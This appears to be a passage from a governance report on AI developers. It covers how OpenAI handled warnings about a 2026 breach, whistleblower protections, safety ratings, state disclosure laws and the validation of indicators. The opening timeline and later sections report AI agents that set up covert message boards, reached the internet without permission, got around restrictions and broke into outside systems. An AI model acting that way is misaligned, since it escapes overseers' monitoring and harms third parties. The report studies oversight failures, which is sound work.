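| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the agents' access credentials and restarted the tests |
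| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and found that its own agents were probably responsible |

The team made its observation in May, about 46 days before the breach began on 11 July. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that its current software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That estimate may overstate the warning time, because OpenAI improved its monitors with what it learned from the incident.

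OpenAI has not explained whether the team that saw the problem in May reported it to anyone. By 27 June the responders had most of the important facts, but on-call staff did not treat them as a reason to stop. They may have thought that tracing the alert to a hacking test explained it, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking, but that did not make the behaviour safe.

In July the warning did not reach the right people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. They repaired a damaged service and blocked a known weakness. The problem was real, but like one of Turner's decoys, it drew attention away from agents that kept looking for ways out. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents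 had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

OpenAI was inconsistent in acknowledging that it should have done better. The critical commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's summary says early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says only that they "could" have. The technical report's wording admits a missed opportunity but not a fault.

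The signals were less clear at the time than they look now. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled in May and June, and if there were hundreds of harmless ones, the advice of 27 June was easier to defend when it was given. A rule requiring staff to stop a test the second time anyone saw agents communicating without permission would have avoided some of this difficulty, because nobody would have had to recognise that this particular alert was serious.

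Two employees had also warned top executives about the monitoring itself months before the breach, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Business Standard's copy of the article adds that they had e-mailed their concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the warning, since its monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the breach. The warning had apparently passed through the first four stages and failed at the last, which a faster alert system would not have fixed.

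OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It is also working on software that would end a test if the people it alerts do not respond quickly. These changes address the failures of 27 June and early July. In the September escape, more than two hours passed between an alert and the stop, which suggests that the changes were not yet working reliably.

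It is still unclear when OpenAI's most senior overseers learned of the breach. The company said that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee helped review the repairs, but did not say when either first heard of the problem. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked in a letter when the committee was informed and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether the committee was warned early enough to use its power to stop work.

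### Alerts that reviewers wrongly dismissed

Anthropic's account of the backlog showed that some of its reviewers wrongly dismissed automated flags on faulty training tasks. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with task owners to make the flags more accurate. Working with the owners could reduce false alarms, but they should not decide which flags to dismiss, because they want their tasks back in training.

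Anthropic did not publish the number of wrong dismissals, and one percentage would not be enough to judge them. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 50 concern real problems. Reviewers uphold 40 of the real alerts and 10 false ones, and dismiss the other 950. Only about 1% of the dismissals (10 of 950) are wrong, but the reviewers have missed 20% of the real problems (10 of 50).

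If an auditor rechecks 100 of the dismissed alerts at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample contains none of the ten mistakes. The auditor should therefore recheck every dismissed alert of the most serious kind, such as a model reaching a network it was supposed to be blocked from, and sample only the rest. The company should report both the share of dismissals that were wrong and the estimated share of real problems that reviewers dismissed.

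Neither figure would reveal a problem that set off no alert. Before the summer, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews after its tests had finished, and on only a sample of the records. It started investigating because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found that its own models had accessed real systems without authorisation. Until then, a manager looking at Anthropic's alerts could have mistaken the lack of warnings for a sign that nothing was wrong.

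### Contracts that discourage former employees from speaking

If nobody inside the company acts on a warning, an employee may leave and warn people outside it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and said that the shares he expected to lose were worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

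After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, although his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company in response. Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked about a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and OpenAI's reported conduct.

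Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in 2024 and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. In its safety framework from October of that year, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who left in 2017, published a critical memoir about the company. Meta took her to private arbitration, and an emergency order barred her from promoting the book. Meta called her allegations false or out of date, but the arbitrator did not decide whether they were true. The publisher kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

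The memoir was mostly about Facebook's politics and its executives' behaviour, so the case is poor evidence of how Meta handles warnings about AI. But a Meta employee who has signed similar terms now knows that the company may enforce them nearly eight years later. Exit agreements are also easy to inspect, because a company usually gives many people the same template. A template without such terms does not prove that people feel free to speak, since they may still fear for their jobs or their shares.

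### From the "right to warn" letter to published policies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter. Seven gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The four who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, a release that safety staff consider reckless may not break any law.

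The letter asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. This last is the most contentious, because an employee could be wrong about the risk and reveal secrets that help a competitor or a hostile government. Companies have good reason to insist that staff try other channels first, if those channels work.

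OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In September 2024, William Saunders, who had signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, told the Senate that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection. He also asked for independent testing of models (Saunders, 2024). OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

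A published policy can still be weak. A letter signed by several senators, from the Office of Senator Schatz, asked OpenAI not only what its reporting channels were but also to whom they reported. A hotline run by the legal department may handle a complaint about a colleague's expenses well, but employees may not trust it with a complaint about the chief executive. Anthropic's 2024 framework let staff report breaches anonymously to its responsible scaling officer, and provided a route to the board if the report was about that officer. A good policy would also cover:

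- decisions that are dangerous but legal
- contractors and former employees
- contact with outside safety organisations, including what staff may tell them
- a date by which the person who reported the concern must receive an answer.

Aviation has a more independent system. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. The regulator, the FAA, normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report to NASA within ten days. An AI developer could similarly pay an outside body to receive reports, so that staff would not have to trust their managers to protect their identities.

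Internal warnings are only useful if someone acts on them. Five people cited in a Reuters report, NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, said employees had raised concerns about weak security with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving it. The sources are anonymous, and the complaints may have concerned different weaknesses. If the same complaint recurred year after year, it would be a repeat finding, which is more informative than the number of complaints.

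### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, and Balesni had tested whether models behave as intended. All three had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for misbehaviour.

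OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking secrets about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report published in Hindustan Times (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

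OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, including these three researchers. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. It also said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

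The researchers dispute that the rules were clear. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Talking to METR was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem.

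In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz replies that the company would say so whether or not it meant it, and that staff will believe it only if they see critics keep their jobs and advance. He also accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

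The evidence is mixed on whether the dismissals were retaliation. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow the development of AI, and there are no reports that the company dismissed the others for it. OpenAI also has reason to worry about secrets, since prosecutors charged one of its engineers that month with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But all three researchers were unusually close to outside scrutiny of the company, and signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than challenging a particular project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company used a leak as a pretext after he had taken security concerns to the board. OpenAI denies this.

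Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. But they can see that, as with Boeing's certification staff, retaliation was possible, whatever the company's motives, because the people who decided to dismiss the researchers worked for the company the researchers had criticised, and no independent person is known to have reviewed the decision first. If a developer had to show an outside reviewer the evidence before dismissing anyone who had recently raised a safety concern, it could still protect its secrets and its staff would have less to fear.

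The rules for OpenAI's new embedded assessors may also discourage private warnings. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule helps prevent leaks, but it also prevents employees who are not on the list from warning an assessor without the company's knowledge.

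### When few reports mean fear

As with workplace injuries, few reports may mean that little went wrong or that employees are afraid to speak up. Two developers could each receive ten reports of serious problems a year from ten different employees. If 12 employees saw such a problem at the first developer and 100 did at the second, then 83% of witnesses spoke up at the first and 10% at the second.

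An anonymous survey can distinguish between staff who saw no serious problems in the past year and staff who saw one but did not report it. An outside firm should run the survey and not publish results for teams so small that managers could guess who said what.

Employees who expect the company to examine their phones may not believe that a survey is anonymous. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them even if someone reads their answers. In one version, everyone privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a serious safety problem because you feared the consequences?" Everyone who gets heads answers yes and everyone else answers honestly, so someone who reads a yes cannot be sure that the person kept quiet.

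Suppose 400 employees take part and 58% answer yes. The coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 8 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 16% of staff have kept quiet out of fear. Protecting privacy this way widens the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, compared with less than 4 if everyone answered a direct question truthfully. For a safety team of 30, the margin would be about 35 points, which is too wide to be useful.

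The most frightened employees may not answer a survey, so a falling response rate is a warning too. If monitoring software finds more problems each quarter while employees report fewer, employees may be afraid to report them, or may assume that the software has already reported everything. Interviews can help establish which. A company that improves its protections for employees who report problems should expect reports to rise at first.

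### Three indicators for warnings

These indicators cover escalation, repeat findings and silence among employees. The thresholds would need testing against each company's own records.

| Indicator | Data source | Proposed trigger and action | Innocent explanation | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the first record of a serious warning until someone who can stop the activity receives it | Times in alert, e-mail and incident records, checked monthly by internal audit | More than 24 hours: the head of security suspends the activity until that person has made a written decision | Staff had already confirmed that the alert was part of a planned exercise | Give the warning a lower severity, or discuss it for days before recording it |
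| Serious problems that return within 90 days of being marked as fixed | Incident log, with an outside reviewer deciding which problems are the same | One case: the activity stops, and someone outside the team that made the repair must approve the restart | Better monitoring has found a minor remnant of the old problem | Record each recurrence as a new kind of problem |
| Share of employees who saw a serious safety problem and reported it | Anonymous survey run twice a year by an outside firm, compared with the number of reports received | Below 70%, or a fall of 15 percentage points: the board's safety committee has outsiders interview staff within 30 days | Several people saw the same problem and knew that a colleague had reported it | Leave out contractors, or define "serious" so narrowly that hardly anyone has seen a problem |

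## What can outsiders see through ratings and disclosure laws?

Most of what outsiders know about ignored warnings at AI developers comes from leaks, resignations and the companies' own accounts of their failures. These appear irregularly and tend to come after something has gone wrong. Ratings published by non-profit groups and disclosures required by law are more regular. Outsiders can learn a good deal from them about what developers promise, less about how developers are organised, and very little about how they behave under pressure.

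### Promises, disclosures and conduct

A rating can measure what a company promises, what it discloses or what it does. For example, a company can promise not to punish employees who raise concerns, publish the full policy, and then dismiss an employee who raises one. Ratings often combine these measures, even though the same company can score well on one and badly on another.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its safety framework promises whistleblower protections. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI's whistleblowing policy only 1.0 out of 10, because the company had disclosed few details of it. OpenAI scored 25% in the first assessment and 5.4 out of 10 in the second. It has a detailed policy, but in a separate document that Stelling and colleagues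 did not count. None of these scores measures how either company treats an employee who complains.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, including governance and accountability. The institute collected public documents, press reports and answers to its own survey until 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach in July. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

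| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The discrepancy matters little, because small differences between companies may not mean much. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed. Suppose four experts graded each domain and their grades typically differed from the average by 0.7. If these differences were independent, a gap of up to about 0.4 between two companies' overall scores could be due to chance. The gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI and between OpenAI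 and Google DeepMind would fall within that margin, but the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would not. The true margin could be smaller, because a strict expert marks every company down.

The overall score is also a poor guide to structure, because governance makes up only a sixth of it. Raising a company's governance grade from a C to a B would add 0.17 to the overall score.

### What the governance grades are based on

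Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate, but the institute has little evidence on it for most companies. The experts received long descriptions of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, while the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and four others contain little more than the fact that they are for-profit companies. None of the four indicators covers bonuses, staff turnover or reviewers' workload. Decision rights come up in another domain, safety frameworks, where the experts criticised the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group.

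The most detailed evidence is an analysis of whistleblowing policies, which scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the others scored above 1.0. Policies with similar averages can differ on individual items. OpenAI got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, while Anthropic got none for either.

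All nine companies scored zero for checking, for at least a year after an investigation, that nobody has retaliated against the person who made the report. They also all scored zero for measuring whether their reporting system works. These items would be among the most informative about a company's conduct, but outsiders cannot tell whether a zero means that the company lacks the practice or has not disclosed it.

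The institute's indicator on reporting culture covers known cases of retaliation, restrictive contracts and leaks. Google's entry includes an AI engineer's claim, which Google denies, that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work. It also includes a sales employee's claim, which a tribunal rejected, that Google punished her for reporting a manager. The second case has little to do with AI safety. Google's size also makes such disputes more likely.

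DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases. Some of the experts thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of complaints. A lack of reports is weak evidence of a healthy culture, especially in China, which the institute says has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers.

Developers volunteered little about staffing in the institute's survey, which asked each company roughly how many technical staff worked on its main safety teams. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described their teams without giving their size.

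Companies that answer such questions candidly may also fare worse than those that don't. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had begun using its model before outside testers finished their work on it. The institute then sensibly recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand, but a company that left the question blank avoided this criticism.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It cannot verify what companies say and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It concedes that its focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The index is therefore most useful for finding missing policies and unanswered questions, though it is also useful for tracking progress. By June 2026, for example, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing a full whistleblowing policy.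 It is unclear whether Anthropic was responding to the ratings, to new laws or to neither.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

The framework study covers a narrower subject in more depth. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Individual criteria had different weights, but the four groups they belonged to, including risk governance, counted equally.

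The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion, was 54%.

Two of the governance criteria show how the ceiling works. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for having a committee of managers responsible for risk and 25% for internal audit. Microsoft scored 0% for the committee and 50% for internal audit. If the criteria had equal weight, G42 would average 57.5% and Microsoft 25%, but a company that combined G42's committee with Microsoft's audit would score 70%.

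Risk governance had by far the largest gap between the ceiling (75%) and the median (20%). The researchers suggest that other industries already know how to govern risk, and that AI developers have not adopted their methods. If so, developers could improve their governance quickly without waiting for new research. The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risk was only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier AI.

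However, the ceiling probably exaggerates what is achievable. Scoring involves judgement, and the highest of 12 scores on each criterion tends to be one where the scorers were generous. Companies with less capable models may also make ambitious promises because they do not expect to have to keep them. The researchers also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework.

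The detailed scores are more useful than the totals because a company could use them to decide which gap to fill first. Eight of the 12 frameworks did not mention an executive whose job is to oversee risk, and seven did not mention internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for its board's safety committee but 0% for internal audit, while Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer but 25% for a board risk committee.

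The researchers checked whether each framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company with a low score may still have the arrangement. Google DeepMind scored 12% for risk governance, but it belongs to a large listed company that may have controls DeepMind's framework leaves out. A high score may also be misleading, as xAI showed when it released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had led people to expect.

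Studying the documents this way does show when a company weakens its promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, and its scores fell. But scores go out of date. The study assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, considered a wider range of evidence, including companies' safety research. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover the events of 2026. An indicator is useful only while someone maintains it. Even commercial governance ratings, which have been far better funded, predicted company failures poorly.

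### What the EU Code asks about structure

Laws can reach information that companies would not volunteer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes furthest on organisational structure. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models that sign its safety chapter undertake to:

- assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risks
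- give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power
- promote a healthy risk culture, for instance through incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

These commitments relate to all four families of signs but leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The Code does not specify how much computing power is enough, and developers do not have to match its examples of a healthy culture.

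Signatories to the EU's AI code of practice send their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### State laws in the US

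California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

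Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these reports, only an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The early alerts at OpenAI in May and June 2026 might not have qualified, so the state could fail to learn of the near misses that would give it time to act.

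SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees whose jobs involve managing serious risks an anonymous way to report those risks, and to update them every month on the investigation. It protects the same employees if they go to the authorities instead. Other employees, such as a product engineer who comes across a problem by chance, may have to rely on weaker general laws.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* supports disclosure as a first step that gathers evidence for future regulation without halting development of a valuable technology. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, finding that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles, including accountability and governance.

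The critics have a point about structure, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its governance but not to improve it. A company could comply by stating that its chief executive makes every decision alone. Breaking a published promise can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The fine is also small, since Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably cost a developer more than the fine.

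New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The public will see the developers' frameworks and the office's annual reports, but not the individual incident reports. The office will not have the routine access to staff and internal records that bank examiners have, so it will depend largely on what developers send.

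Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will be able to examine internal evidence that a company's published framework leaves out. How much outsiders learn will depend on how much of each audit report becomes public and on what the auditors check. Anthropic's voluntary outside reviews, for example, covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risks low. A company with a weak framework could pass an audit limited in that way.

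In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. All three would help correct weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives neither the government nor the public a right to see the auditors' findings.

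### Auditors with access to the inside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors argue that public disclosure can never be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. They want independent auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. The auditors would interview staff and see records of decisions and of how the company divides its computing power.

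The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives them more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

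An auditor at level 2 could measure many indicators that outsiders cannot, such as refused requests for computing power and releases made against the advice of safety staff. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Critics of private auditing usually object that companies will prefer auditors who are easy to please. Brundage and colleagues propose protections including standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it as long as developers pay the auditors. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business if audits became common.

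Audits can also go out of date quickly, so the proposal combines periodic reviews of governance and culture with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. A finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. As Bhopal showed, even a current and accurate audit does not protect people unless someone is required to act on it.

The table below shows what outsiders can learn about each family of signs from these sources, company filings and the press. The third column shows what regulators and auditors could obtain with a legal right or contract that covered it, which they often lack today.

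| Family of signs | What the public can see | What a regulator or auditor could obtain | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Executives' pay at listed companies; promises to pause, and changes to them | Bonus rules, pay committee records and funding contracts | How managers decide on promotions and individual bonuses; informal pressure to meet a launch date |
| Safety staffing | Well-known people who leave; names of teams and occasional headcounts | Staff lists, turnover, division of computing power and length of review queues | Requests that staff never made because they expected a refusal; shortcuts taken by tired reviewers |
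| Decision rights | Bodies and powers named in safety frameworks; some corporate documents | Committee minutes, release approvals and logs of overruled advice | Objections that someone talked a colleague out of making; decisions made in private conversations |
| Handling of warnings | A few whistleblowing policies; incidents that companies disclose or the press uncovers | Reports of critical incidents, records of alerts and interviews with staff | Problems that employees saw but never reported; minor near misses that nobody recorded |

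## How could indicators for AI developers be validated?

Anyone can roughly test whether well-rated companies fail less often by comparing public ratings with known incidents. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. These four companies also have the highest overall scores and the highest governance grades of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index.

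There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, so if all nine had been equally likely to disclose a break-in, this exact match between good governance and disclosed break-ins would have occurred by chance only once in 126 times. Researchers usually take a result that unlikely seriously, but it doesn't show that good governance causes break-ins, because the companies also differ in how many dangerous tests they run and how much they disclose.

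### Why the highest-rated companies had the break-ins

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) traced incidents at three of the companies to one testing firm, Irregular. The firm builds simulated networks in which models can practise hacking, and some of these networks were mistakenly connected to the real internet. Google's break-ins also happened in tests that Irregular ran, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A company that never tests its models' hacking skills cannot have this kind of accident. The index gives credit for outside testing, so hiring a firm like Irregular can raise both a company's score and its risk of such an accident.

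The shared supplier also means the four disclosures are not four independent pieces of evidence. Irregular said that Meta's incident involved a fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* points out that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was different because OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, while the other three companies blamed badly configured tests.

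Disclosure affects the result too. The index scores companies on how they report serious incidents, so a company that admits more tends to score higher. The four disclosures were not all voluntary. Meta confirmed its break-in after *The Information* reported it, and Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google's score also came after the failure it was supposed to predict, because its model broke into three companies in May and the institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June.

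Associated Press' timeline, which runs to 24 October, lists no similar break-in by a fifth developer. Outsiders have since found other problems at xAI. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that xAI's Grok Bot assistant made 31 unapproved attempts to reach company data at the security firm NewCore, whose software blocked them all. Another firm, Claroc, found that links created by xAI's app-building tool had exposed documents belonging to thousands of users, including xAI. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* says xAI did not respond until Claroc tagged Elon Musk on X.

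Both problems suggest that xAI's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, although neither was a break-in during testing. If xAI had also disclosed a break-in, the list would have had five companies, and the probability of it including all four of the highest scorers by chance would have been 5 in 126 (about 1 in 25) instead of 1 in 126.

### How many runs, and how many disclosures?

To adjust for exposure, researchers need to know how many times each company ran a hazardous test. News reports rarely include the tests in which nothing went wrong, an omission that AI Central's *Profitable Panic* criticises. A total is available for Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular has not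 said how many of its tests ended in a real attack.

Anthropic's figures give a rate of about two incidents per 100,000 runs. An equally careless developer that did only 5,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of having any incident to disclose. Because Anthropic had only three incidents, its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. A rival would have to be much better or worse before anyone could detect a difference.

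The number of incidents depends heavily on how "incident" is defined. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, yet OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Marcus (2026) acknowledges in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

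Incidents also take a long time to become public. The security company Manifold examined 59 harmful incidents involving AI agents and found a median delay of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true median is probably longer, because Manifold could not include incidents that companies were still keeping secret. Researchers should therefore wait several months before counting a quarter as free of incidents. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, so in most cases outsiders could not tell whether the company's structure had contributed.

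### How long would a conventional test take?

Even with complete disclosure, there are too few developers for a conventional statistical test. Researchers could compare the number of incidents at companies with weak and strong structures. They would usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. If a weak structure doubles the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 40%, they would need about 82 company-years of data in each group, or 164 in total. Ten developers, half of them with weak structures, would take more than 16 years to produce that much data.

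This calculation is optimistic because it treats each year at a company as independent, when the same executives, software and habits carry over from one year to the next. If any two years at the same company had a correlation of just 0.1, and no company moved from one group to the other, ten developers could not provide more information than 100 independent company-years, however long the study lasted.

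Three years of data from ten developers could reveal only a very large effect, such as a rise in the yearly risk of failure from 20% to 70%. For rarer and more serious failures, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% a year would take more than 460 years of data from ten developers.

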